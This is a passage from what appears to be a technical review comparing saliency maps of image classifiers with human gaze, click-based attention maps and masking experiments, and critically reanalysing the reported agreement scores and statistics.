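| X-rays | ResNet-50, Score-CAM | 78.5% | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
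| X-rays | Transformer, LRP | 81.3% | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| X-rays | Transformer, mostly frozen, LRP | 73.8% | 0.65 | 0.56 | −0.04 |
| X-rays | Mamba, LRP | 63.6% | 0.82 | 0.87 | −0.01 |
| Faces | ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 96.3% | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Faces | Transformer, LRP | 97.9% | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Faces | Mamba, LRP | 97.2% | 0.36 | −0.28 | −0.11 |

On birds and faces, ResNet-50 agreed best with gaze on all three measures, although the transformer was more accurate. Part of this agreement may come from center bias, and the study reports no central-map baseline to show how much.

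Each type of network has its own saliency method, so the table cannot show whether a difference comes from the network or the method. On X-rays, changing the method for ResNet-50 raised the Pearson correlation from 0.15 to 0.35, while switching to a transformer and its method barely changed it.

### High overlap without correlation

Mamba's X-ray maps have the highest overlap scores in the table but almost no correlation with gaze. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an image has four cells, and the two maps are

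- gaze: 0.27, 0.23, 0.27, 0.23;
- model: 0.27, 0.27, 0.23, 0.23.

The two maps differ by at most 0.04 in any cell, so their Jensen-Shannon similarity is about 0.998 and their chi-square similarity about 0.994. Every value is 0.02 above or below the mean of 0.25. The two maps' deviations from the mean have the same sign in two cells and opposite signs in the other two, so their products cancel and the Pearson correlation is exactly 0. The similarity scores are high because both maps are nearly flat, even though their small variations are unrelated.

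The Mamba result, high overlap without correlation, is more likely to mean that both maps spread over most of the image. Stefani and colleagues conclude instead that the model finds the right region but distributes its saliency within that region differently from the radiologist. But if both maps picked out the same limited region, the correlation would normally be high. Adding four cells to the example that both maps leave at zero does not change either overlap score, but it raises the Pearson correlation from 0 to 0.99 because both maps are now zero in the same half of the image.

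Mamba scored 0.82 on Jensen-Shannon similarity and 0.87 on chi-square similarity on X-rays, but a completely uniform map can reach similar scores. The published Jensen-Shannon values are too low for the formula above, which cannot give less than 0.94 when the chi-square similarity is 0.87. They fit a version that subtracts the square root of the divergence from 1, using natural logarithms. With that version, a map with 0.25 in each of four cells scores 0.83 against a gaze map of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and its chi-square similarity is 0.89. Scoring a uniform map against the real gaze maps would show whether Mamba's maps did any better.

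Other results also give reason to doubt that Mamba's overlap scores are a success. Mamba was the least accurate network on X-rays, and its chi-square similarity rose from 0.73 on the training images to 0.87 on the test images, a much larger change than for any other network.

The transformer shows a similar pattern. Freezing most of its weights during training raised the overlap scores on X-rays but lowered the correlation from 0.16 to −0.04 and accuracy from 81.3% to 73.8%. Stefani and colleagues suggest that freezing may make explanations more meaningful in medical imaging. Since the correlation fell, it is more likely that the overlap scores rose because the maps became flatter.

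### What expert gaze can validate

The X-ray gaze data in that comparison come from *Creation and validation of a chest X-ray dataset with eye-tracking* (Karargyris, Kashyap and colleagues, 2021), which recorded one radiologist's gaze as he dictated a report on each image. About a third of the images were normal. On images of patients with pneumonia or heart failure, he made more fixations, mainly on the lungs and heart. On normal images, his gaze "skips around the image without focus". These images contain no abnormality, so a network's evidence for the label "normal" has no obvious location either.

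His task also differed from that of the networks, which learned to predict the diagnosis that doctors made from each patient's symptoms, laboratory tests and X-ray. The radiologist knew only that the images came from an emergency department, and he named pneumonia and heart failure much less often than they appeared in the original reports. A network may therefore learn signs of the final diagnosis that he had little reason to examine.

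These recordings come from only one reader, so they provide no human ceiling. The eye tracker's error averaged 17 pixels horizontally and 54 pixels vertically on a screen 1,080 pixels high. An error of this size matters little for an enlarged heart but could move a recorded fixation off a small nodule.

Researchers can use gaze from several radiologists to check how much of their agreement is specific to an image. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) used 91 X-rays, each read by five radiologists. One radiologist's gaze map had an average Pearson correlation of 0.632 with the combined map of the other four. A filled outline of the lungs and the area between them reached 0.637, although it contains no information about disease. The best Grad-CAM maps reached 0.437.

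To correct for this shared habit of looking at the lungs, the researchers averaged gaze over all the X-rays and aligned the result with each patient's chest. A map's corrected score was its correlation with the radiologists' gaze on the image minus its correlation with this average. A radiologist's map scored only 0.028, the lung outline −0.187, and the best Grad-CAM map 0.029.

Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can be as similar to a radiologist's gaze as another radiologist's gaze is. Their corrected correlation supports this, but the values for Grad-CAM maps and for radiologists are both barely above the 0 expected from a random map. Before the correction, the Grad-CAM maps had a correlation of 0.343, far below the radiologists' 0.632. Radiologists also scored higher on a second corrected measure, at 0.558 against 0.529, where chance is 0.5.

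In the same experiment, the network produced a separate saliency map for each possible finding. When Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues combined only the maps for findings that the network predicted were present, the correlation with gaze was 0.252. Combining the maps for all 14 labels equally raised it to 0.437, probably because radiologists check for every kind of abnormality and so look at regions that turn out to be normal. Including maps for absent findings makes the combined map more like the radiologists' search, but not a better explanation of the diagnosis.

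Gaze contains some information about where an abnormality is. In the REFLACX recordings, radiologists' gaze on an image correlated at 0.380 with the abnormalities they later marked on it, compared with 0.326 for average gaze over all images. The difference is small because radiologists also examine the healthy areas of an X-ray that has only one diseased area. A saliency map for "pneumonia" that highlights only the infected area may therefore score low against gaze from the whole reading.

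Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues recorded radiologists' gaze and speech as they dictated reports, and found that fixations were most likely to fall inside the ellipse marking an abnormality about 2.5 seconds before the radiologist mentioned it. Gaze from the few seconds before a mention should therefore be a better reference for the saliency map of a single finding than gaze from the whole reading.

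## The ClickMe maps and the accuracy of image classifiers

Image classifiers have become far more accurate since 2012, but they may not rely on the same evidence as people. To test this, researchers need human attention maps for many ordinary photographs. The online game ClickMe supplied them for 196,499 images from ImageNet, the standard collection for training and testing classifiers.

### Clicktionary and ClickMe

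ClickMe grew out of Clicktionary, a smaller two-player game that Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues (2017) introduced in *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* One player, the teacher, sees a photograph of 300 × 300 pixels, while the other, the student, sees a blank square. The teacher clicks on a starting point and moves the mouse to reveal patches of 18 × 18 pixels to the student. The student types guesses until one names the object. A general name is enough, such as "dog" for a border collie.

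Each pair of teacher and student scores better the fewer patches they need. Once the teacher has started, the game keeps adding patches until the student gets the answer or skips the image. Each new patch must be close to the previous one, which prevents teachers from scattering patches over the image. The human attention map is the average of all the teachers' patches for an image.

Forty-six people took part in the first experiment and 14 in the second. Linsley and colleagues randomly split the players in each experiment into two halves. The rank correlation between the halves' average maps was 0.88 in the first experiment and 0.79 in the second. Pairs who needed fewer patches produced more concentrated maps, which also agreed better with one another.

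Pairing players made it impractical to cover more than a few hundred images. In ClickMe, the game described in *Learning what and where to attend* (Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues, 2018), a neural network therefore replaces the guessing player. The remaining player sees a photograph with its category written above it and paints the parts that are most informative for recognizing the object. The network receives a version in which only those parts are visible. A round ends when the correct category is among the network's five best guesses, or after seven seconds. Players earn more points for finishing sooner, and the highest scorers won gift cards.

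Over about eight months, 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps, or 2.4 per image on average. The network recognized the object in about half of the rounds, but the dataset includes the maps from the other rounds too. Players usually painted the faces of animals, even of snakes, and the wheels, engines or cockpits of vehicles.

After blurring, two players' maps of the same image had an average rank correlation of 0.58. When the maps were of different images, the correlation was 0.18, which reflects shared habits such as painting near the center. A later study split each image's players into two halves and found an agreement of 0.66 between them. That is lower than in Clicktionary, probably because far fewer people marked each image.

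### What a network partner may do to the maps

Because points depend on the network, players might learn to paint what helps the network instead of what would help a person. Linsley and colleagues argue that they did not. The average player saw 380 images from 1,000 categories, too few to learn the network's preferences for each category. The 200 most frequent players were no more successful in the second half of their rounds than in the first (53.61% and 53.64%). Ten images appeared in both games, and their ClickMe and Clicktionary maps correlated at 0.59. Maps from two separate Clicktionary experiments had correlated at 0.55 on the same images, so replacing the human partner with a network made no visible difference, although ten images is a small sample.

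These checks are good evidence that players did not adapt to the network. But the network also determines when a round ends, which can affect a map even if the player ignores the network. If the network recognizes a dog from its muzzle, the map contains only the muzzle; otherwise the player keeps painting and adds the ears, the legs and perhaps the tail. To speed up recognition, the network also received a patch of 21 × 21 pixels for each 14 × 14 patch the player painted. This is more than twice the area, so the map may show less of the image than the network needed.

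As in VQA-HAT, players have no reason to continue after revealing one sufficient region. Once a shark is recognized from its fin, the surrounding water stays hidden, so a classifier that also uses the water will agree less with the map.

### Gradient maps from 84 classifiers

Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared the ClickMe maps with gradient maps from 84 classifiers. Most of the classifiers were convolutional networks, but they also included ten vision transformers and 13 networks trained to be robust to noise or to deliberately misleading changes in the image. The researchers chose gradient maps because the method works on any network and has no settings to tune. For each ClickMe image from ImageNet's validation set, they averaged the players' maps and measured the rank correlation between this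 average and each classifier's gradient map. They divided the result by 0.66, the agreement between one half of the players and the other.

Of the classifiers, DenseNet121 agreed most with the ClickMe maps, reaching 38% of the human agreement. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8% on ImageNet, reached only 22%. BagNet33 had the same agreement as ConvNeXt with an accuracy of 63%. Fel and colleagues conclude that agreement has worsened as accuracy has improved beyond DenseNet121's.

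These scores correspond to correlations of about 0.25 for DenseNet121 and 0.15 for the other two. The percentages are slightly too high, because the 0.66 comes from comparing one half of the players with the other, while the classifiers are compared with the less noisy average of all players. This affects every classifier equally, so the ranking doesn't change.

To control for center bias, Fel and colleagues averaged all the ClickMe maps into one and compared this fixed map with the map for each image. Only 42 of the 84 classifiers had gradient maps that matched people's maps better than this average did, even though the average contains no information about the particular image. ConvNeXt's score of 0.15 is even lower than the 0.18 for two players' maps of different photographs, although the two papers may have prepared the maps differently.

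The same decline appeared on 200 images from Clicktionary, which had no network partner, and classifiers' agreement with the two datasets was strongly correlated (0.77). This helps rule out ClickMe's network partner, VGG16, as the cause. VGG16 dates from 2014, and if the ClickMe maps had favored the regions it needs, older classifiers might have had an advantage over newer ones.

### Hundreds of newer classifiers

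*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025), a preprint since published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, extends the comparison to hundreds of classifiers from a public library. The library covers a decade of designs and training methods, and every model in it was last trained on ImageNet. The paper measures accuracy on a version of ImageNet that allows several correct labels per image, which five people had also labeled. 111 models were as accurate as people, and four were more accurate.

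The saliency maps were smoothed gradients, which average the gradient over slightly altered copies of the image to reduce noise. Agreement with ClickMe rose with accuracy up to an adversarially trained Wide ResNet50, a network trained on images with small changes designed to mislead it. Its agreement was about 50%, and agreement fell steeply among more accurate models. The paper calls the 50% a share of variance, but the earlier ClickMe papers used similar wording for a ratio of correlations. If the 50% is also such a ratio, the correlation was about 0.33, and the network's maps and the ClickMe maps shared only about a tenth of their variance.

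Linsley and colleagues also found that a model's training data and training method predicted its agreement with the ClickMe maps, but only among models less accurate than the Wide ResNet50. The researchers conclude that the newest classifiers recognize images differently from people, using background textures, watermarks and other cues that people ignore.

The turning point itself is weaker evidence than it may appear. It is the model with the highest agreement, so every more accurate model scores lower by definition, and a line through the best scores has to fall after that point. The size of the fall is more informative. In the 2022 data, ConvNeXt's agreement was more than 40% lower than DenseNet121's.

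The best model also differs between the two studies. The 2022 comparison included 13 robust networks, but an ordinary network ranked first. The choice of models or the smoothing of the gradients may explain the difference.

### Does the decline come from the gradient maps?

The most accurate classifiers differ from older ones in design and training, and gradients may describe some designs less well than others. The rectangular patches in transformers' gradient maps are a possible sign of this. If newer networks have less informative gradients, their maps will agree less with people's even if they use the same image regions as older networks.

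To test whether fine detail caused the decline, Fel and colleagues shrank the maps by factors of 4 and 16. The decline remained in both cases, so pixel noise and patch patterns are unlikely to explain it, since much of both should disappear at the coarser scale. However, shrinking a map does not help if its gradients are high in the wrong part of the image, as they sometimes were for the network that could rely only on handwritten digits.

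Results for other saliency methods suggest that the choice of method matters a great deal:

| Network | Human maps | Saliency method | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Clicktionary | Sensitivity analysis | 0.03 |
| VGG16 | Clicktionary | Class activation map | 0.06–0.10 |
| VGG16 | Clicktionary | Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | 0.33 |
| Vision transformer | ClickMe | Gradient | about 0.19 |
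| Vision transformer | ClickMe | Attention Rollout | 0.39 |

The VGG16 results come from the first Clicktionary paper. With sensitivity analysis, which is close to the gradient method, the network appears to share nothing with people, while with LRP it reaches about 40% of the agreement among people. For the class activation map, Linsley and colleagues chose the version that agreed best with people. They concluded that people and networks use different features, but the differences between saliency methods for this one network are as large as the differences between networks in the 2022 study.

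The transformer results come from Fel and colleagues, who report a gradient score of 28.7% of the human agreement. With Attention Rollout, the same transformer would have ranked above DenseNet121 and every other classifier in the comparison. But Rollout is not specific to a class, and its score hardly changed (0.38) when the neural harmonizer, a training method that rewards agreement with ClickMe, more than doubled the gradient score. Rollout may only highlight the main object in the picture.

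The 2018 ClickMe paper took each network's maps from the strength of activity in its middle layers. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 44% of the agreement between two players, and a variant called SE-ResNet-50 reached 64%, a correlation of about 0.37. That is well above the best of the 84 gradient scores, but SE-ResNet-50 was trained on a reduced set of images and classified only a third of the test images correctly. It was also slightly less accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50, so higher agreement did not go with higher accuracy here either.

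Adversarial training is another complication because it directly alters the quantity that a gradient map measures. The misleading changes used in training are usually computed from the gradient of the network's error with respect to the pixels. A robust network may therefore score well because it uses more of the regions that people use, or because its gradients show more clearly which regions it uses. In his thesis, Fel also links robustness to human-like explanations for networks whose output can change no faster than their input, but that link is compatible with both possibilities.

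Evidence from neurons avoids this problem because it does not involve saliency maps. Linsley and colleagues cite a benchmark that uses the activity inside a network to predict how cells in a monkey's visual cortex respond to images. Predictions improved as ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70%, then worsened as accuracy rose further. The growing difference between accurate networks and primate vision is therefore probably not just a product of gradients. But the benchmark does not measure which part of an image a network relies on, and the evidence about that still comes mainly from gradient maps.

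### Other reasons for a real decline

Even if the gradient maps are accurate, the decline may not mean that newer classifiers rely on worse evidence. Fel and colleagues suggest that the best networks may have become more accurate than people and found valid cues that people don't use, or that they may exploit accidental regularities in ImageNet. They consider the second explanation at least as likely, because many ImageNet labels are wrong, which makes a very high score hard to interpret.

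The tasks also differ. ImageNet requires a classifier to tell an English foxhound from other breeds, whereas a Clicktionary student only had to type "dog". A face may be the quickest way to show that something is a dog, but identifying the breed may require seeing the coat or build. As classifiers get better at such distinctions, they could rely more on parts that players had no reason to reveal. This applies less to ClickMe, where the exact category had to be among the network's top five predictions.

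### Attention and performance within a network

The earlier study *Understanding More about Human and Machine Attention in Deep Neural Networks* (Lai, Khan and colleagues, 2019) reached the more favorable conclusion that networks perform better when their attention is closer to people's, at least on tasks that depend directly on attention. It compared networks' attention with human gaze on three tasks: outlining the most noticeable object in a photograph, classifying birds, and recognizing actions in videos.

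Each network had five versions. One had no attention module, and its map was computed from the strength of its features. Two learned their own attention weights, one scaling them with softmax and the other with sigmoid. The fourth learned its weights with human gaze as a target, and the fifth used the human gaze maps in place of learned weights. The table shows the results for ResNet, the strongest of the three networks tested on photographs. Agreement is the probability that the map gives a higher value to a point where people looked in this image than to a point where they looked in other images. This comparison corrects for center bias, and a score of 0.5 is chance.

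| Source of the attention map | Outlining score | Agreement | Bird accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature strength | 0.802 | 0.726 | 53.4% | 0.692 |
| Learned, softmax | 0.817 | 0.699 | 54.8% | 0.674 |
| Learned, sigmoid | 0.813 | 0.704 | 55.0% | 0.666 |
| Learned from gaze | 0.820 | 0.791 | 55.3% | 0.654 |
| Human gaze itself | 0.828 | 0.900 | 55.6% | 0.808 |

The version that used human gaze performed best on both tasks. But among the three versions without gaze data, better performance came with lower agreement with people on both tasks. On birds, even the version trained on gaze agreed less with people by this measure, although it came closest to them of the four on a second measure, information gain. The differences in bird accuracy are small for a test of 982 images.

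Gaze had an unfair advantage on the outlining task. The dataset excludes fixations outside the boxes around the noticeable objects, so the gaze maps already contained part of the answer. The improvement shows that this information is useful to a network, but it is weak evidence about whether a network that finds the object by itself needs to rely on the parts of the image people look at.

Results for action recognition were mixed. On one set of film clips, using human gaze early in the network gave an average precision of 0.736, compared with 0.707 for the best learned weights. When attention was applied late in the network, softmax weights did slightly better than human gaze (0.717 against 0.711). Lai and colleagues conclude that agreement with people is not the key to recognizing actions correctly.

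These results do not contradict the ClickMe trend, because Lai and colleagues mostly changed the attention within one network, whereas the ClickMe studies compared different networks. Lai and colleagues' results across networks also show higher accuracy without closer agreement with gaze. With softmax weights, ResNet classified 54.8% of the birds correctly and the older AlexNet 24.4%, but their agreement with gaze was almost the same (0.674 and 0.676).

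Lai and colleagues also criticize mouse-based maps as noisy and rank correlation as too sensitive to center bias. They were writing about VQA-HAT, but ClickMe also uses mouse-based maps and rank correlation. The fixed average map in the 2022 study partly addresses the second criticism, since its score shows how high a correlation center bias alone can produce.

### Generative and discriminative training

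It is easier to tell whether training affects agreement when the network's design stays the same. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained one design with 11 mixtures of two goals, discriminative and generative. Discriminative training teaches a network which label belongs to an image, while generative training teaches it which images are likely to occur.

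One set of outputs can serve both goals. Let f(x, y) be the network's score for image x and label y. Then

- the probability of label y for image x is exp f(x, y) / Σ exp f(x, y′), where the sum runs over all labels y′;
- the probability of the image itself is proportional to Σ exp f(x, y′).

Discriminative training teaches a model to produce the usual output of a classifier. A setting α determines how much this goal counts relative to the generative one, from 0 for purely discriminative training to 1 for purely generative training. Agreement with the ClickMe maps was highest at α = 0.3. A mixture of the two goals also matched people best on the study's five other comparisons, which included judgments of gloss and the use of shape over texture.

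The design and the data stayed the same, so they cannot explain these differences, though they might explain differences among the 84 classifiers. The low score at α = 1 is expected, because that network never learned any labels and its class scores are arbitrary. The rise between α = 0 and α = 0.3 suggests that a classifier's agreement with people depends partly on what else it has to learn about images.

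A moderate amount of generative training could also have produced the peak by making the gradient maps clearer, without changing which parts of the image the classifier uses. Generative training, like adversarial training, works directly on gradients. It repeatedly changes an input in the direction that the gradient indicates and uses the result as a training example. To save computation, Chang Ortega and colleagues trained the networks on ImageNet pictures compressed by a separate network called an autoencoder, so they had to translate the saliency back into pixels through its decoder. The autoencoder does not account for the peak by itself, because without the additional training it scored lower than the mixtures.

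## How the human task changes the map, and tests by masking

The ClickMe maps record the parts of a photograph that players chose to paint. A different task might have marked different parts, so a network's score may depend partly on the task. *Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity* (Langlois, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) compares six human measures on the same 25 images. The human data come from 79 new experiments with 7,810 participants, plus gaze recordings from an earlier study.

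### Six measures of the same images

| Measure | What people did | Reliability | Correlation with the shared part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch ratings | Rated how recognizable or informative small circular patches were | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Change sensitivity | Judged whether a red dot on the image had moved by six pixels | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Spatial memory | Put a dot back where they remembered seeing it | 0.63 | 0.42 |
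| Gaze, three tasks | Viewed freely, looked for what stood out, or looked for a named object | 0.87–0.92 | 0.73–0.81 |

Reliability here is the agreement between two random halves of the data. In the spatial memory task, each person sees a dot where the previous person put it and then places it from memory. After 20 people, the dots have drifted toward landmarks in the picture.

The three gaze tasks correlated well with one another (0.72 to 0.86), but spatial memory correlated only weakly with gaze (0.14 to 0.17). Noise explains little of the weak correlation, because two measures of the same thing with these reliabilities would still correlate at about 0.75. People therefore have no single attention map for an image, although some tasks give similar maps.

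Langlois and colleagues used principal component analysis to find what the six measures have in common. This method finds the weighted sum of the six maps that captures the most of their variation, which in this case was 53%. They then compared this sum with maps from five types of image classifier, blurring each network's maps by the amount that gave the best match.

The best match came from AlexNet, a simple network from 2012, with a version of Guided Backpropagation that averages the map over noisy copies of the image. Its correlation with the shared part was 0.71, compared with 0.36 to 0.65 for the individual measures. Langlois and colleagues conclude that the best network maps predict what the human measures share rather than what is specific to each. However, some of the increase follows mathematically from combining the measures. Given the correlations in the table, a map that correlated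 at 0.52 with every measure would correlate at about 0.71 with their combination.

As in the ClickMe comparisons, the scores depended heavily on the saliency method, which explained 36% of their variation. The network's design explained 25% and its training images 1.5%.

### Why built-in attention weights scored lower

Some of the networks had an attention module that learns to weight image locations during training. Langlois and colleagues compared these weights with Guided Backpropagation maps from networks of the same type without the module.

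| Network type | Built-in attention weights | Map computed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| VGG | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-110 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.32 | 0.63 |

The paper does not explain the gap, but a likely reason is that Guided Backpropagation acts much like an edge detector, as the tests with random weights showed. Blurring its maps highlights visually detailed areas, which people tend to look at and find informative. Two older models of human gaze support this explanation. They use cues such as local contrast and enclosed shapes instead of a trained network. Langlois and colleagues found that these models predicted the human maps about as well as the best network maps did.

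The built-in weights in both ResNets are class activation maps, which show evidence for particular classes. Methods of this kind also scored poorly when researchers applied them afterwards, averaging 0.27, compared with 0.38 for built-in weights and 0.51 for the Guided Backpropagation family. Scores therefore seem to depend more on whether a map traces visual detail or class evidence than on whether it is built in. The higher scores of the maps computed afterwards are not evidence that they describe the networks better.

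### Drawing and gaze on objects, rooms and landscapes

The effect of the human task also depends on the picture. In *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas*, Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues (2023) had 25 people classify the same 60 photographs three times. The first time, an eye tracker recorded their gaze. The second time, they deliberately looked at the areas most relevant to their decision, and the third time they outlined the most relevant area. The photographs showed objects (lighthouses and windmills), indoor scenes (offices and dining rooms) or landscapes (deserts and wheat fields).

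The researchers combined all participants' data into one map per task and compared these maps with Grad-CAM maps from a ResNet-152 network. For the overlap score, they kept the top 5% of each map and measured how much of that area the two maps shared. Two areas placed at random would score about 0.05. They also calculated the Pearson correlation between the full maps.

| Human task | Overlap, objects | Overlap, indoor scenes | Overlap, landscapes | Correlation, all images |
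|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gaze | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Deliberate gaze | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Drawing | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.54 |

Participants' drawings overlapped most with the network's maps on objects, and only about as much as chance on landscapes. A lighthouse is easy to outline, but any patch of a desert is as good as another. Some participants outlined all the sand, while others outlined a small piece of it. Together, the participants' drawings covered 60% of the average landscape, so the choice of the top 5% was probably close to arbitrary.

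The correlation hardly changed with the type of image. For drawings of landscapes it was 0.55, although the overlap was only 0.06. Müller and colleagues recommend the overlap score for comparing where people and networks focus most, and the correlation for comparing how their attention is spread over the whole image. They suggest using drawings when the relevant region is obvious and gaze when it is not. Ordinary gaze is usually enough, because the two gaze tasks gave similar maps.

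### Recognizing an object from part of the image

Masking directly tests whether a viewer can recognize the object from the regions a map marks, which comparing two maps does not show. Researchers keep only the pixels that the map ranks highest, hide the rest, and have a person or a network identify the object. The test is causal because they change the image and observe the effect, but it shows only what the *viewer* of the masked image can do with the remaining pixels.

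*Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* (Müller, Thoß and colleagues, 2023) applied this test to the same 60 photographs. Participants read a category name, saw 5% of an image, and decided whether the two matched. In the harder version, which had 24 participants, wrong names always came from the most similar category, such as "windmill" for a lighthouse. The table shows the error rates.

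| Source of the visible 5% | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 4.0% | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Drawing | 4.2% | 9.0% | 10.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 6.0% | 15.0% |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 16.2% | 19.4% |

The overlap scores predicted these results poorly. Grad-CAM overlapped most with the human maps on objects, but people made more than three times as many errors on objects when shown its regions as when shown the human ones. Grad-CAM often showed the base of a lighthouse and hid the top, which is easier to recognize. On landscapes, where the maps overlapped least, the error rate with Grad-CAM did not differ significantly from the rate with either kind of human map.

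When the network classified the same image pieces as people, the saliency method that worked better for each type of image was largely the same for both. Their results differed on the pieces taken from human maps, so a region that helps people does not necessarily help the network to the same degree.

Human maps don't always show what best helps people recognize a scene, either. Müller and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants ranked 50 segments of a scene by relevance. Participants put the main object first and left out much of its surroundings. New participants then needed fewer segments to recognize the scene when the segments appeared in a network's order than in the human order. People may not know which parts of a scene they rely on, so a map of what they select can miss useful context.

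### Correct and incorrect masks

Langlois and colleagues tested whether network maps that agree better with human maps also highlight regions that are more useful to people. They made masks from three saliency maps of AlexNet: smoothed Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM and Score-CAM. Each mask left about half of a grayscale image visible. Participants, 3,600 in all, saw masked images for 200 milliseconds each and chose the words that best described them. In half the trials, the mask came from a different image and was rotated at random.

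People recognized more with the correct mask than with the wrong one for all three saliency methods. With correct masks, they did best with Guided Backpropagation, whose maps had also agreed best with the human measures, which links that agreement to an effect on recognition. However, the researchers excluded any wrong mask that correlated at 0.4 or more with the correct one. This probably removed many masks with the same center bias, which may have made the correct masks look better.

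The researchers also reversed the test by giving networks images masked with human maps, using the masks from all 24 other images as controls. Every type of human map worked better on its own image than on the others. The advantage was larger for patch ratings than for gaze, consistent with the patch ratings' higher correlation with the network maps.

The score for this test was N/(r + N), where N is the number of classes and r is the rank of the network's original answer after masking. This measure is lenient because if the original answer falls from first to fifth place among 1,000 classes, the score falls only from 0.999 to 0.995, although the network now gives the wrong answer. The result shows that networks are sensitive to the regions in human maps, but not that those regions are enough for correct classification.

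### Recognition under time pressure

Two viewers may rely on the same region but need different amounts of it. Fel and colleagues measured this difference by showing people and networks the same partly hidden images, a method that doesn't require a saliency map of the network.

The experiment used 200 photographs from Clicktionary, half of animals and half of vehicles. Starting from the pixel that the Clicktionary map ranked highest, a program uncovered a connected region containing between 1% and 100% of the important pixels. It then moved this region to the center and filled the rest of the image with noise. The images were grayscale.

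The 199 participants saw each image for 400 milliseconds and had another 150 milliseconds to press a key for "animal" or "not an animal". (An appendix gives the total as 650 milliseconds instead of 550.) Each person saw only one version of each photograph. For the networks, the researchers checked whether the top prediction among the 1,000 ImageNet categories was an animal. They adjusted the human and network scores for performance on the full images and compared how quickly accuracy rose as more pixels became visible.

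As in the comparison with ClickMe maps, more accurate classifiers tended to behave less like people. An ordinary vision transformer used the visible pixels less efficiently than people did. BagNet33, one of the less accurate networks, matched people most closely. These results support the ClickMe finding without relying on gradient maps.

BagNet33 adds up evidence from small patches and ignores how they are arranged, so it may do well when the surroundings are missing without recognizing objects as people do. Networks that depend on the whole scene, or that react badly to noise, will look less human in this test even if they use the uncovered region in ordinary photographs.

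Networks whose maps agreed more with ClickMe maps also tended to behave more like people in the timed test, with a correlation of 0.51. For Clicktionary maps, the correlation was only 0.21 and not statistically significant, even though these maps determined which pixels were visible in the test. A network's map resembling the human one is therefore weak evidence of how much of the region the network needs.

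### Choosing a saliency method with MAPS

Muzellec, Kashef Alghetaa and colleagues (2025), in *MAPS*, used masking to compare saliency methods. They first tested the approach on pairs drawn from 11 networks, using 12 saliency methods and images of ten kinds of object. For each pair, they masked images with the first network's saliency maps, gave them to both networks, and checked whether the same masked images were easy or hard for both.

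Two networks that rely on similar regions should respond similarly to the same masks. In most cases, saliency methods that gave the two networks more similar maps also led to more similar patterns of accuracy. For ResNet-50, the correlation between the two rankings of methods was 0.70. The best method overall was Noise Tunnel Saliency, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. Its average correlation between the networks' accuracies was 0.73, modestly higher than the 0.66 for Deconvolution, the worst method.

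Muzellec and colleagues then tested 56 people on 40 images masked with maps from ConvNeXt, the network whose accuracy on individual images was most like people's. Participants saw each image for 100 milliseconds and chose between two objects. With only 5% of the pixels visible, they were right 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. ConvNeXt's gradient maps had agreed poorly with the ClickMe maps, so a network's map can evidently be useful to people even when it agrees poorly with a human map.

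Besides aiming for high accuracy, the researchers measured consistency, the correlation between people's accuracy on the masked images and on the original ones. If a mask preserves the evidence that people normally use, the images they find hard should stay hard when masked.

The study compared the ConvNeXt masks with two alternatives. One showed the object without its background. The other used Bubbles, an established method that shows an image through small, randomly placed openings and records which openings lead to correct answers. The resulting human attention map is based on performance rather than on where people look or what they select. The Bubbles maps for 40 images required about 36,000 trials.

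The object alone gave an accuracy of 0.93 but a consistency of only 0.38. At one cutoff, the regions found with Bubbles gave an accuracy of 0.83 and a consistency of 0.56. Muzellec and colleagues conclude that the object alone poorly explains how people recognize these images. That may be right, but 40 images are too few to be confident, since a correlation of 0.38 from that many images has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.08 to 0.62.

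People were more accurate with the ConvNeXt masks than with the Bubbles masks. Consistency was also higher, but not significantly (p = 0.07). ConvNeXt's own accuracy on the masked images predicted people's accuracy on the original images about as well as the Bubbles experiment did, which suggests that a network could replace many human trials.

The evidence that the best saliency method beats the worst at this prediction is weaker than the paper reports. The paper gives a p-value of 0.009, but its test statistic (t = 1.888 with five degrees of freedom) gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.06. Tests with two monkeys on the same images also favored Noise Tunnel Saliency over Deconvolution (p = 0.019).

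### Unusual images and sufficient regions

Masked images are unusual inputs that can disrupt a network whatever the mask hides, as the black patches in the breast MRI study suggested. Masking can also improve performance. *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019) tested three saliency methods on a network that recognizes emotions in faces. The network was most accurate with about 30% of the pixels visible, outperforming its accuracy on the original test images. The three methods could be clearly ranked by people's accuracy on the masked images, but not by the network's.

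People have a different advantage, because the shape of a mask can reveal the answer. If the visible pixels follow the outline of an airplane, a person may recognize the airplane even when the pixels themselves show little. This could help explain why people do so well with only the object visible, or with a few percent of the pixels from a detailed gradient map. A control that kept the mask's shape but replaced the pixels inside it with noise would measure this effect.

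Even without these problems, people's success would not show that the network used the same region. The three masks in Langlois and colleagues' recognition experiment all came from AlexNet, so the choice of network cannot explain why people did better with one of them. The experiment shows which saliency method finds regions that help people, and choosing a method on that basis would favor plausibility over faithfulness.

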